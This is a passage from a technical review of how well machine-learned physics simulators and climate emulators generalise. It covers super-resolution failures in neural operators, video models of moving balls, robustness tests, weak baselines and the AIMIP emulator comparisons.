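| Known limits hold | Evenly mixed water develops streaks | Errors between the limits |
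| Predictions converge as the grid is refined | The drop's width keeps changing with the number of grid points | A wrong equation, solved consistently |

A network that made dye diffuse at twice the correct rate would pass all four tests. The width of a small drop grows with the square root of the diffusion rate, so the predicted drop would be about 41% too wide, an error that a single measurement of the width would reveal.

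Developers can also force a network to pass by rescaling the dye after every step to restore the correct total. The total is then right by construction and no longer provides evidence about the network. Rescaling also does not move misplaced dye to the right place. Molecular models that conserve the wrong energy have the same limitation.

A symmetry test is valid only if the real system has the symmetry. Turning a tank onto its side changes the flow if gravity matters, and a square tank looks the same only after quarter turns.

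### Changing the grid

The continuous equation contains no grid, so a network that had learned it should give the same answer on 16 points as on 128, apart from details too fine for 16 points to show. Developers of Fourier neural operators had reported that their networks could do this without further training, which they called zero-shot super-resolution. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators* (2025), Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues tested the claim on three standard problems: flow through a porous material (Darcy flow), a simple equation whose solutions form shocks (Burgers' equation), and turbulent flow (the Navier–Stokes equations).

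The researchers separately tested two things that change with the grid, the number of points and the amount of fine detail in the data. In the first experiment, they removed all fine detail, so that every grid could represent the same functions, and changed only the number of points. Networks trained on porous flow at one resolution made large errors at others. Much of the error was in fine ripples that were in neither the training data nor the test data. In the second experiment, they kept 128 points and changed the amount of fine detail. The networks failed again, whether the test data had more or less detail than the training data.

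When both changed together, as they do in practice, the error varied between resolutions by about tenfold for turbulent flow, about twofold for Burgers' equation, and least for porous flow.

The experiment with identical functions is the better evidence that a network has learned its training grid, because the training data contained all the detail the network needed. A failure on more detailed data could instead result from detail missing in training. One known cause of grid dependence is aliasing, in which a grid with too few points makes a fast wave look like a slow one. A grid of r points can represent waves of up to r/2 cycles. Squaring a wave with 6 cycles produces one with 12, which a grid of 32 points represents correctly but a grid of 16 points records as 4 cycles. The function σ creates fast waves in a similar way. The same network with the same internal numbers can therefore perform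 a different calculation on each grid, and training corrects the result only for the grid it uses.

Sakarvadia and colleagues added the equation to the training objective, giving violations of it a weight of 10%, 25% or 50%, but training on data alone always produced lower test errors. Two designs that restrict a network to coarse detail predicted that detail well but not the finer detail. Training on several resolutions at once worked better, even when most of the examples were coarse and therefore took less compute. But the other resolutions are then part of the training data, so success on them is no longer evidence that the network has learned the continuous equation.

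Subedi and Tewari prove that in some cases no learning method could succeed. They construct a set of very simple laws that agree at every point of the training grid and differ between the points. One example is enough to predict perfectly on the training grid. On a grid m times finer, however, any method must have an average squared error of at least

(a²/4)(1 − 1/m)

for some law in the set, where a is the smallest size the input can have at any point. With a = 1 and a grid twice as fine, that is 0.125, however many examples the method receives. This is another case in which the data cannot single out one law.

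Success becomes possible if the functions are smooth. In one dimension, if neither the true output nor the network's output ever has a slope steeper than c, then

error on the finer grid ≤ 2 × error on the training grid + 8c²/N²

where both errors are average squared errors and N is the number of training points. With c = 1 and N = 128, the last term is only 0.0005. But the true solution can be smooth while the network's output is not. An error of 0.1 × sin(128πx) vanishes at all 128 training points and is 0.1 in size at every new point of a grid twice as fine. Its slope reaches 40, so the guarantee is almost worthless for such a network. Only a test on the finer grid would show the problem.

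### Videos of moving balls

Some developers hope that models trained to generate video will learn how objects move. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this with simulated videos of coloured shapes. The videos showed three kinds of motion: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways that falls under gravity. The researchers trained models with 22 million to 310 million adjustable numbers on 30,000 to 3 million videos of each kind of motion. Each model received the first three frames of a video, enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest. The researchers measured the balls' speeds from the generated pixels.

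For motion at constant speed, the largest of these models had an average velocity error of 0.012 within the training range. This is nearly perfect, since measuring the speeds in the original videos already gave an error of 0.010. For speeds and sizes outside the training range, its error was 0.427. More data did not reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model's was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. An even larger model, with 456 million adjustable numbers, did no better.

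Under the simple law tested here, the ball keeps its speed. To find out what the models did instead, Kang and colleagues trained one on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4). When given frames of a ball at a medium speed, the model tended to show it speeding up or slowing down towards one of the trained ranges. When the gap between the ranges was smaller, the model mostly got the medium speeds right. Models of collisions also did well on combinations of speeds that were missing from training but surrounded by training examples, and badly on combinations outside the region those examples covered.

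Another model, trained only on speeds from 2.5 to 4, made slower balls move too fast. When the researchers added mirror images of the training videos, some slow balls suddenly turned around. These reversals broke the law of inertia, even though the training data now had perfect left-right symmetry. The model could still have passed a mirror test if it reversed balls equally often in both directions.

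Kang and colleagues conclude that the models copy the most similar training case. The reversals suggest that similarity does not mean similarity in velocity, because a ball moving right at a speed of 1 is closer to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5. To see which attributes matter, they trained models on two combinations, such as red balls and blue squares, and tested the other two. Blue balls turned into squares and red squares into balls, without exception in 1,400 tests, although no object in the training videos ever changed shape. Comparing the attributes in pairs gave the ranking

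colour > size > velocity > shape

where the model kept the attribute on the left and changed the one on the right. Colour has no effect on how these objects move, so a model that had learned mechanics would have no reason to rely on it. The order of the other attributes may depend on the values chosen, since the speeds differed by a factor of four and the sizes by only a factor of two.

The models did better at combining familiar objects in new ways. Each video combined four of eight object types, such as jars, bars and balls, and the researchers kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. When the 456-million-parameter model had trained on six combinations, human judges found 67% of its videos of new combinations physically implausible. With 60 training combinations, they found only 10% implausible. A plausible video can still be inaccurate, but the improvement shows that more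 varied training data helped, whereas more data of the same kind had not.

### Larger models and built-in motion

In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three video generators that other developers had trained on general video. One of them, CogVideoX-5B, has about five billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the largest model in the earlier study. The researchers requested specific values for physical quantities, such as the strength of gravity or the bounciness of a ball, and calculated the actual values from the motion in the videos. On videos made by an ordinary simulator, this calculation recovered the correct values almost exactly.

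None of the generators measurably followed the requests where the researchers could estimate a response. In two of them, the value depended on the seed, the number that sets a video's random starting point. CogVideoX-5B gave about the same gravity with one seed whatever the request, and a different value with another seed that also barely changed with the request. Averaging over seeds would hide this pattern. The videos often looked smooth and closely fitted a law of motion with the wrong constant.

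This confirms that a larger model can still get simple mechanics wrong, but it does not confirm the explanation. If the model copied the nearest familiar value, the result would depend on the request, but Khanbayov and Kurban found that neither this pattern nor a single default value fits their data. The gravity test also relied on a still image and a text prompt, such as one that places the scene on the Moon, so CogVideoX-5B may have failed to connect the words with the motion. The researchers acknowledge that their plain synthetic scenes were also unlike ordinary video.

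*Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models generally do worse when several laws apply in sequence than when one applies, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) finds that the internal states of video models contain a readable signal of whether a scene is physically plausible, even when the videos they generate are implausible. As with the orbit predictors, this does not mean that the models use the signal.

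The most successful repair builds motion into the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How the World Evolves*, describe a network that converts each frame into a small set of coordinates and then updates them in a fixed order:

new acceleration = acceleration + learned correction

new velocity = velocity + new acceleration

new position = position + new velocity

They compared it with the smallest type of model from the original study, on the same simulator. The table gives the average error in position.

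| Motion | Video model, inside / outside training range | Built-in motion, inside / outside |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 0.081 / 0.705 | 0.044 / 0.046 |
| Thrown ball | 0.076 / 0.459 | 0.031 / 0.040 |
| Collision | 0.057 / 0.191 | 0.051 / 0.078 |
| Bouncing | 0.064 / 0.243 | 0.057 / 0.075 |

After training only on red balls moving from left to right, the network also correctly predicted a blue square moving from right to left. But much of this success comes from the built-in steps. Acceleration is constant for the first two kinds of motion, so if the coordinates follow the ball, the learned correction should be zero. Collisions and bounces are better evidence of learning, because the network has to predict when and how the motion changes.

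Further training can also help. In *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025), researchers again supplied part of the law, by rewarding an existing video model for motion with constant acceleration. The model's predictions improved for higher drops, faster throws and steeper ramps than those in the extra training.

### Small targeted changes

A simulator can also fail on inputs very close to its training data. *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, *Cell Reports Physical Science*, July 2026) examined models from climate science, quantum chemistry, fluid dynamics, the physics of quarks and gluons, and wireless communication. In all five fields, small structured changes to the input could destabilise a model that was accurate under normal conditions, and the pattern of failure differed between fields.

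A preprint by the same group, *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (2024), explains the method. The researchers calculate in which direction each input value would increase the model's error, then move every value slightly in that direction:

x → x + ε × sign(slope of the error with respect to x)

For comparison, they make changes of the same size in random directions. In a test on aircraft wings, a network predicted the pressure at a set of points, and they moved those points by about 3%. Random changes generally left the error below 10%, while targeted ones raised it to as much as 20%.

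A model that responds more strongly to targeted changes than to random ones is at fault only if it responds more than the real system would. Even a formula that correctly averages 10,000 temperatures shows such a gap. Raising every temperature by 0.05 degrees raises the average by 0.05, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by 0.0005, a hundredth as much.

The methane test comes closest to answering this. The researchers moved the atoms by about 1% and recalculated the correct energies and forces with a quantum-mechanical program. The network's predictions were badly wrong, especially after targeted changes. But it had trained on only 160 arrangements of the molecule, so the result may not hold for models with much larger training sets. In the weather test, the researchers changed the starting state by about 5% but compared the forecast with the weather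 that followed the original state, so some of the error could be a correct response to a different start.

When a model has thousands of inputs, independent measurement errors are unlikely to match the combination of changes that most increases its error. But a badly calibrated satellite can shift many readings the same way, and a test that adds independent random noise to each reading would miss the effect.

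### What weak comparisons leave standing

Developers often justify these simulators by their speed. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 76 papers available by April 2023 that claimed to beat a standard solver on equations related to fluids, and judged 60 of the comparisons unfair. Some papers compared a fast, rough network with a slow, highly accurate solver, although a solver also runs faster at lower accuracy. Others used a solver that was inefficient for the problem.

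The two researchers repeated ten comparisons using better solvers, which outperformed the AI models in seven. The original Fourier neural operator's advantage shrank from a factor of 1,000 to 7.

These findings make the published errors less impressive, but they concern speed and do not mean that the error figures are wrong. The improved solver in the Fourier comparison used a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, which suggests that the accuracy to beat was fairly low. An error of 1% means little unless the reader knows how much computation an ordinary solver needs to achieve the same.

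The choice of which results to publish affects reported accuracy more directly. In a random sample of papers whose abstracts reported experimental results, about 95% mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, the physicist McGreivy describes trying a physics-informed network on a simple equation from plasma physics. It needed extensive tuning, and on slightly harder equations no amount of tuning gave a decent solution. McGreivy never published the failures as a paper. Published error figures may therefore be correct for the problems shown but a poor guide to the next problem. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells such simulators, replied that AI may do better on complex industrial problems, which the review did not cover.

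### Transfer to new systems

Developers train a physics foundation model on many physical systems so that users can adapt it to others. If it works on a system that wasn't in its training data, it may have learned something general, such as how waves travel or how substances mix.

The case for transfer is mostly practical. According to *ai for science at the royal society*, an account of a panel discussion, pretrained models usually give a better starting point than random parameters. The panel also considered whether a model trained on weather could help with the airflow around cars, and concluded that it would always need further training on the new system.

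A better starting point is valuable when each training example takes a supercomputer hours to produce. But it is weaker evidence that the network learned a shared law, because the further training can supply the knowledge, as it apparently did for the supernova in the experiments on orbit predictors. A fair test would train a pretrained network and an untrained one on the same few examples, then compare them under conditions those examples do not cover. It should also include a network pretrained on unrelated data, since pretraining might help simply by making the internal numbers easier to adjust.

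## Climate emulators compared with the observed record

Developers of a fluid simulator can run a conventional solver whenever they need another test case, but developers of a climate emulator have less than half a century of global satellite observations of the atmosphere, and they use most of them for training. An emulator that reproduces the warming of those years may have learned how the atmosphere responds to warmer seas, or only a pattern peculiar to that record.

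### From six-hour steps to decades

ACE2-ERA5, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, takes the current state of the atmosphere, x(t), along with inputs b(t) that it does not predict, such as sea surface temperature. It then computes the state six hours later. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator*, give the quantity that training minimises as

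average of |x(t + 6 h) − N(x(t), b(t))|²

where N is the network. In a run over decades, where each output becomes the next input, the user also supplies observed values of b(t) at every step. Within weeks, the simulated weather no longer matches the actual weather, because small differences in the atmosphere grow. That is acceptable for climate work. As Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, explain, the goal is to estimate how the statistics of the weather change under new conditions, not to predict a particular day.

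A slow trend has very little effect on the training objective. According to ERA5, the land surface warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014 (one kelvin, K, equals one degree Celsius of warming). That is about 0.00002 K per step over almost 50,000 six-hour steps. Each training example also starts from a recorded state that already includes all the earlier warming, so a network could ignore the trend and still make excellent six-hour forecasts. In a long run, the network has to produce the warming through its response to its inputs.

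But the long-term record also affects which network developers release. Rucker and colleagues mention that developers often train many versions and keep the one with the smallest error over a long trial run. A close match with the average climate of recent decades is therefore partly a result of this selection.

Baxter, Rucker and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, describe several ways an emulator can get a past trend right for the wrong reason. One without inputs for carbon dioxide, ozone or aerosols can attribute their effects to the sea temperatures, which changed over the same period. One that does receive carbon dioxide can use it as a shortcut. An emulator can also reproduce the training record regardless of how it should respond to its inputs. Baxter and colleagues therefore tested both whether an emulator agreed with ERA5 and whether its temperatures,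 humidity and winds fit together, and fit its inputs, as established physics requires.

### Eight emulators, one protocol

They took their main results from the AI Model Intercomparison Project, or AIMIP, whose first phase Henn and colleagues describe. Its rules follow those of AMIP, a comparison of physics-based atmospheric models that began in 1989. Participants train their emulators on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and run them through 2024 five times, with the last ten years as the test period. The emulators receive the seasonal cycle of sunlight, along with monthly sea surface temperatures and sea ice cover interpolated to each emulator's time step.

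AIMIP does not allow carbon dioxide as an input, although physics-based models now normally receive it in such runs. Its concentration has risen so steadily that an emulator could use it to identify the year. The average for 1997, for example, was 363 parts per million, and the level has been higher ever since. A network could associate that level with the year's strong El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific, and reproduce the event's effects without learning what causes them. Henn and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the ban. Sea temperatures have also risen, so an emulator can still learn effects of carbon dioxide from their correlation with sea temperatures, whether or not the seas cause them.

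The eight emulators produce weather in quite different ways. They also handle land differently, which matters because they can't be given a sea temperature there.

| Emulator | How it produces the weather | What replaces sea temperature over land | Land warming, 1981–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, NeuralGCM-HRD | Conventional solver plus a network | Learned values | Close to ERA5 |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Steps between daily averages | A constant | Similar to ERA5, but with sudden jumps |
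| DLESyM | Six-hour steps | Values interpolated from the nearest seas | Weaker than ERA5 |
| cBottle-1.3 | Separate snapshots | A constant | Similar to ERA5, then too cold after 2014 |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Six-hour steps | Its own predicted land temperature | Very weak |
| MD-1.5 | One-month steps | A constant | Slight cooling |

The eight attempts are not all independent. The two versions of NeuralGCM share the same simulated atmosphere and differ in output resolution, and ArchesWeatherGen builds on the forecasts of ArchesWeather. DLESyM's training data ran to June 2016, which broke the rules slightly by including a year and a half of the test period.

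Most of the emulators matched average conditions in ERA5 more closely than GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model that Henn and colleagues included for comparison. This is a modest achievement, since nobody had tuned GFDL-CM4 to ERA5. The emulators also reproduced most of the atmosphere's response to El Niño. Their errors were generally larger in the test period, when most of the emulators were too cold.

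### Warming over land

The emulators disagreed much more about trends. Baxter and colleagues pooled all the runs and gave the range containing the middle 90%. For land warming from 1981 to 2014, that range was −0.28 to 1.18 K for the AIMIP emulators and 0.63 to 1.06 K for physics-based models. The negative values come from MD-1.5. Without it, the emulators' range was 0.26 to 1.24 K, still more than twice as wide as the physics-based models'.

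How an emulator fills in the missing sea temperatures over land does not explain these differences. ArchesWeather, cBottle and MD-1.5 all use a constant, but their results range from warming similar to ERA5's to slight cooling.

Even a trend of the right size can be misleading. In the runs of the two ArchesWeather emulators, the global land temperature jumped between 1981 and 1994, at a different time in each run. The jumps began in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, and nothing similar happened on the real Earth. An early upward jump steepens a straight line fitted through the run, so the jump counts as warming. When Baxter and colleagues accounted for the jumps separately, the ratio of land warming to ocean warming fell by 34% for ArchesWeather and 19% for ArchesWeatherGen.

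cBottle warmed about as much as ERA5 during the training years, but in the test period that followed, its land temperatures moved back towards their long-term average. For 2015 to 2024, land temperatures in cBottle, ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5 were 0.85 to 1.1 K too low. Most of the other emulators kept warming at about the same rate as before.

### Cooling with nothing to cause it

The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere has cooled. Physics-based models attribute this to rising carbon dioxide and the loss of ozone. The AIMIP emulators received neither as an input, yet most simulated the stratospheric cooling. Baxter and colleagues attribute this to an omitted variable. The seas warmed as the stratosphere cooled, so a network can learn to predict a cooler stratosphere when the seas are warm. This rule is a lookalike that works as long as sea temperature and carbon dioxide rise together.

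ACE2.1-ERA5 was an exception, with almost no trend in the stratosphere. Given its inputs, that is closer to the physically correct response. But the standard comparison, which ranks emulators by their agreement with ERA5, would score it lower on this variable than emulators that respond incorrectly.

The southern jet stream is a less clear case. This band of strong westerly winds has moved towards Antarctica in summer. Physicists link such shifts to a growing temperature difference, about 10 km up, between the subtropics and the polar region. This difference acts on the winds through large travelling eddies. Most emulators reproduced the shift, and those with a larger increase in the temperature difference generally shifted the jet further. But ACE2.1-ERA5 and ArchesWeatherGen moved the jet without any increase in the difference.

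This may mean that the two emulators learned where the jet went without learning why. However, the link is fairly loose even in physics-based models, where the correlation between the two trends is 0.39, so the temperature difference accounts for only about 15% of the variation in jet shift between runs. Physics-based models with a full set of inputs also exaggerate the increase in the temperature difference, at 1.55 K compared with 0.84 K in ERA5, because they cool the polar air too much. The cooling stratosphere is better evidence of a wrong mechanism, because the emulators had no input that could have caused it.

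### A wind cycle that ended with the training data

The winds high above the equator switch from easterly to westerly and back about every 28 months. This cycle, the quasi-biennial oscillation, arises within the atmosphere, and sea temperatures do not set its timing. To produce similar cycles after 2014, an emulator would need to have learned the mechanism, because it would have no record of those years to reproduce.

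cBottle was the only emulator to produce the cycle. In all five of its runs, the correlation between its winds and those in ERA5 was 0.98 from 1980 to 2014, where 1 would be a perfect match. From 2015 to 2024, it was −0.1.

cBottle's match with ERA5 in the training years was already too close to come from a learned mechanism. Those 35 years contain about 15 cycles, so a simulation that generated its own cycle, with a period only 3% too long, would end almost half a cycle out of step. A realistic simulation would therefore probably have correlated less well with ERA5 than cBottle did.

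cBottle's design explains how it managed this. It generates each snapshot separately from the month's sea temperatures and the date, so it has no way to carry a wind pattern forward in time. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it retrieved the state of the stratosphere from the pattern of sea temperatures. No two months have exactly the same pattern, so the pattern can identify a month in the training data. Banning carbon dioxide had removed one clock, but the sea temperatures provided another.

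The same emulator, cBottle, reproduced much of the year-to-year variation in land temperature. With trends removed, its yearly land temperatures correlated with those in ERA5 at 0.78 in the training period and 0.87 in the test period, although the land became too cold overall. Sea temperatures largely determine land temperatures from year to year, so cBottle had a real relationship to learn. A test of one variable therefore cannot show whether an emulator as a whole has memorised its data.

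The other emulators did not reproduce the cycle even in the training years. Their equatorial winds varied too little or without a regular period. One likely reason is that AIMIP requires only seven vertical levels, two of them in the stratosphere.

### Freezing carbon dioxide

Researchers can test what a trend depends on by holding one input constant and running the emulator again. Baxter and colleagues performed this ablation on ACE2-ERA5, an older version of ACE2.1-ERA5 that does take in carbon dioxide. They ran it 37 times with observed sea temperatures, sea ice and carbon dioxide, then another 37 times with the same sea temperatures and sea ice but with carbon dioxide fixed at its average over the training years.

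Modellers have run a similar experiment with physics-based climate models, setting the seas to observed conditions while holding carbon dioxide and other outside influences at preindustrial levels. The table shows the land warming from 1981 to 2014 in both cases.

| | All inputs change | Only the seas change |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models | 0.90 K | 0.60 K |
| ACE2-ERA5 | Similar to the physics-based models | Essentially none |

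The physics-based models kept two thirds of their land warming because their warmer seas heat and moisten the air that reaches land. ACE2-ERA5 lost its land warming, although its seas warmed exactly as before. Its warming trend in the tropical atmosphere also fell to almost zero.

When all inputs change, ACE2-ERA5 and the physics-based models give about the same total warming, so the historical trend alone could not have revealed that they divide it differently. Suppose the effects of sea temperature and carbon dioxide simply add up. In the physics-based models, the seas then contribute 0.60 K and the other influences 0.30 K, while in ACE2-ERA5, practically all of the warming comes from carbon dioxide. If carbon dioxide had risen as it did but the seas had warmed only half as much, the physics-based models would give 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 K, and ACE2-ERA5 would still give about 0.9 K. Because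 the two inputs rose together, the record contains little information about how to divide the warming between them.

The comparison is not exact. The physics-based experiment also froze aerosols and ozone, so it removed more than the ablation of ACE2-ERA5 did. And the frozen runs of ACE2-ERA5 paired recent sea temperatures with a lower, fixed level of carbon dioxide, a combination that never occurred in its training data.

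Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, avoid the first problem by studying ACE2-SHiELD, an emulator trained on the output of the physics-based model SHiELD. They could run SHiELD under the same frozen conditions to get the correct answer. With carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level, near-surface air in ACE2-SHiELD warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, much less than in SHiELD. The emulator correctly kept the stratosphere at a roughly constant temperature, so it had learned carbon dioxide's effect there but exaggerated its effect on near-surface air.

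They then used SHiELD to generate new training data in which the seas warmed by 1 K per year while carbon dioxide jumped to a random level every 30 days. An emulator trained partly on these runs predicted the right warming when carbon dioxide was held constant. A version trained without the random data, but with simulations at one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide, also got the warming roughly right, except that its stratosphere was too cold. Developers who train only on ERA5 cannot generate such data, because nobody can rerun the last 50 years with different carbon dioxide levels.

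Removing the carbon dioxide input did not solve the problem for ACE2.1-ERA5. With only sea conditions to learn from, it barely warmed, and Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason. Yet it responded to El Niño about as well as most of the other emulators. A correct response to a temporary, regional warming of the sea is therefore not good evidence of a correct response to a slow, global one. NeuralGCM also had no carbon dioxide input but did warm, so the outcome depended on each system's inductive bias as well as on the data.

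Freezing carbon dioxide affected some trends more than others. A wavelike pattern in the summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe has grown stronger. With carbon dioxide frozen, ACE2-ERA5 kept 31% of its trend in this pattern, the same share as the physics-based models kept in their own experiment. On a second measure, which ignores the pattern's position, ACE2-ERA5 kept 68% and the physics-based models kept 69%.

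But the trend was too weak in both the emulators and the physics-based models. On the first measure, ERA5's value is 3.70 metres per second, higher than in any run of either kind of model. In the emulators, the winds high above the Pacific also responded too weakly to tropical Pacific sea temperatures. So an emulator does not automatically reproduce a trend that is in its training data. This makes a successful match somewhat more informative, though not about the trend's cause.

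### Where physics-based models and the record fall short

The physics-based models are also an imperfect standard. Their best-known error is in the tropics. The air about 10 km up has warmed faster than the surface, as expected, but the models overstate the warming at that height by almost a factor of two. Researchers suspect that the parametrizations of storm clouds cause the error.

ACE2-ERA5 and NeuralGCM came closer to ERA5. Rucker and colleagues suggest that the two learned a better representation of storms from short-term weather. But ACE2-ERA5's warming in the upper tropics nearly disappeared in the frozen runs, where only the seas changed, which weakens this explanation. NeuralGCM supports the explanation better because it has no carbon dioxide input and must produce its warming from the seas. However, the versions of NeuralGCM that Google trained for AIMIP warmed the upper tropics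 more, about as much as the physics-based models. Since NeuralGCM's advantage depends on the version, it is hard to attribute to a better representation of storms.

Rucker and colleagues also found that ACE2-ERA5 matched warming at different heights outside the tropics better than either NeuralGCM or the physics-based models. This surprised them, because NeuralGCM includes a conventional solver and ACE2-ERA5 does not. Both emulators reproduced the especially fast warming of the Arctic, probably largely because they received the observed retreat of the sea ice as an input.

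The emulators did less well at estimating how much hotter the hottest day of the year has become. In the US Southwest, both underestimated the trend, which fell within the range of the physics-based models. In the Midwest, the physics-based models overestimated the trend and NeuralGCM estimated it correctly.

Both emulators performed about as well in years excluded from their training as in the training years. ACE2-ERA5, however, was trained on data from before and after its excluded years, 2001 to 2010. Sea temperatures and carbon dioxide levels in that decade mostly fell between values in the training data, so this tested interpolation.

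In some cases, the record itself may be wrong. ERA5 shows the air about 1.5 km above the tropical oceans getting drier until the 1990s and then moister. Physics-based models show it getting steadily moister, and most emulators show a small increase or almost no change. Two other reanalyses disagree with ERA5, whose early drying may be an artefact of changes in its input observations. If so, the emulators were right not to reproduce the drying, although Baxter and colleagues could not determine why they didn't.

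### Inherited errors and new ones

An emulator that disagrees with observations may have copied the error from its training data or introduced it itself. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, distinguished these cases by comparing emulators with their "parents", the models or reanalyses that supplied their training data. ACE2-SHiELD and ACE2-ERA5 were especially useful because they share a design but have different parents.

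The number of hot days in each emulator clearly came from its training data. From 2001 to 2010, SHiELD had between 1.2 and 3.2 times as many hot days over land as ERA5, depending on the threshold used, from 25 °C to 35 °C. ACE2-SHiELD reproduced this excess to within about 3%, even though it had not trained on those years. ACE2-ERA5 had about as many hot days as ERA5. ACE2-SHiELD therefore accurately emulated a model that had too many hot days, and more training on the same data would not have corrected the excess.

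The second error is that temperature anomalies over land fade too quickly in the ACE2 emulators, though not in their training data, SHiELD and ERA5. Rain-soaked ground cools the air over the following weeks as the moisture evaporates, while dry soil lets the air heat up, so a warm spell over land tends to leave traces in later temperatures. Zhang measured this persistence by correlating temperature anomalies on one day with those some days later. In summer, the correlation fell below 0.1 after 12 days in SHiELD and 11 days in ERA5, but within 8 days in the emulators. Large-scale pressure patterns persisted about as long in the emulators as in their training data, so those patterns do not explain the difference.

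The emulators do not track soil moisture. To check whether this mattered, Zhang correlated evaporation with rain that fell 14 to 30 days earlier. In summer, the correlation in the ACE2 emulators was only 17% to 23% as strong as in their parents. When Zhang removed the part of the parents' evaporation that same-day soil moisture could explain, more than 90% of the correlation disappeared. Doing the same with land surface temperature, which the emulators do track, removed none of it.

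NeuralGCM does not track soil moisture either, and it too lost most of the link between rain and later evaporation. Yet its summer land temperatures seemed to persist about as long as ERA5's, though this result depends on how the calculation treats the warming trend. Zhang suggests that this persistence may come from the lower atmosphere instead of the land. A user who checked only temperatures might conclude that NeuralGCM had learned how soil affects the air, and then trust it to simulate how a drought makes a later heatwave worse. It could not do this correctly without some record of how dry the soil was. ERA5 is also an imperfect reference, because its evaporation and soil moisture come largely from a land model.

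### Too little variety

Many users want emulators because they need little enough computing to be run hundreds of times, which should show how extreme the weather can get. This only works if the runs differ by realistic amounts. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the AIMIP emulators with five physics-based models. It measured how much monthly land temperatures varied between runs of the same model, which reflects the atmosphere's natural variability, and how much they varied between models.

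| Variance of monthly land temperature (K²) | Emulators | Physics-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs of one model | 2.37 | 2.84 |
| Between models | 0.73 | 2.18 |

They left out cBottle and MD-1.5, whose runs varied even less. cBottle's runs varied less partly because of its design, since its snapshots are largely separate and average out over a month. The five emulators also produced milder extremes. The threshold for the hottest 1% of months over land was more than 1 K higher in the physics-based models, mostly because their seasonal swings were larger.

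To see whether the emulators or the physics-based models were more realistic, Landsberg and colleagues ranked each monthly value in ERA5 among all the simulated values for the same place. If the simulations vary by the right amount, the ERA5 values should fall evenly across the ranks. ERA5 temperatures fell too often at the extremes of the emulators' range, so that range was too narrow. The physics-based models' range was too wide, by a larger margin, so the emulators were better calibrated overall. However, the emulators were trained on ERA5, unlike the physics-based models.

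These figures are for monthly temperatures, so they do not contradict Baxter and colleagues, who found that the emulators differed from one another two to six times as much as physics-based models did on trends in temperature and humidity. Monthly temperatures depend mostly on the seasons, and ERA5 contained at least 30 examples of the seasonal cycle for every emulator to train on, but only one example of the long-term warming. Training on the same reanalysis made the emulators agree on the seasons but not necessarily on the trend, so their close agreement from month to month is not a sign that they also agree about a warmer climate.

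## Climate emulators run in climates they never saw

People mostly want climate emulators to simulate warmer climates, which nobody has observed. To test an emulator outside its training conditions, researchers need a reference to compare its results with. A physics-based model can provide one for any climate, but the two may agree because both are wrong in the same way. Researchers can also test the emulator on observations withheld from training, but these include nothing like a world 4 K warmer. For a few simple disturbances, they can compare the emulator's response with what theory predicts the atmosphere should do.

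### Oceans warmed by 2 and 4 degrees

The groups in the AIMIP comparison reran their simulations of 1979 to 2024 with every sea surface temperature raised, once by 2 K and once by 4 K. Henn and colleagues compared the results with a 4 K run of the physics-based model GFDL-CM4. In that run, the air over the sea warms about as much as the water, and the air over land warms more. The emulators disagreed far more than in the historical runs.

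| Emulator | Land values supplied in place of sea temperature | Response near the surface |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Learned values | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| DLESyM | Interpolated from the seas, so they rose too | Close to GFDL-CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | A constant, left unchanged | General warming, but no extra warming over land |
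| cBottle-1.3, MD-1.5 | A constant, left unchanged | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Its own predicted land temperature | Too little warming over the sea, cooling over land |

The cause could be as simple as the fill values used over land. Where an emulator used a constant there, warming the seas by 4 K changed the contrast at every coast. But the two ArchesWeather emulators also used a constant and still warmed over land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 used no constant and cooled. Henn and colleagues conclude that the fill values do not necessarily explain the differences, and that the design of the networks must matter too. The fill values also cast some doubt on DLESyM's success. It received warmer values over land as well as over the sea, so part of its land warming may have come straight from its input. A run with only the sea values raised would show how much.

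The three emulators that cooled over land had also reproduced the global warmth of 2015 to 2024 least accurately, so comparing emulators with held-out observations from that decade gave some warning of the worst failures. The training years were less useful, since cBottle had matched the land warming in them. But the held-out comparison did not reveal that the ArchesWeather emulators would miss the extra warming over land.

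An emulator passes this test if it agrees with one physics-based model. That agreement is fairly reassuring for land warming, because observations also show land warming faster than the sea. It would be less reassuring for warming about 10 km above the tropics, where physics-based models have overstated past warming by almost a factor of two. An emulator that matched them there in a warmed run might share their error. The experiment is also artificial, because real oceans warm unevenly, and carbon dioxide rises as they warm.

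### The ocean of 6,000 years ago

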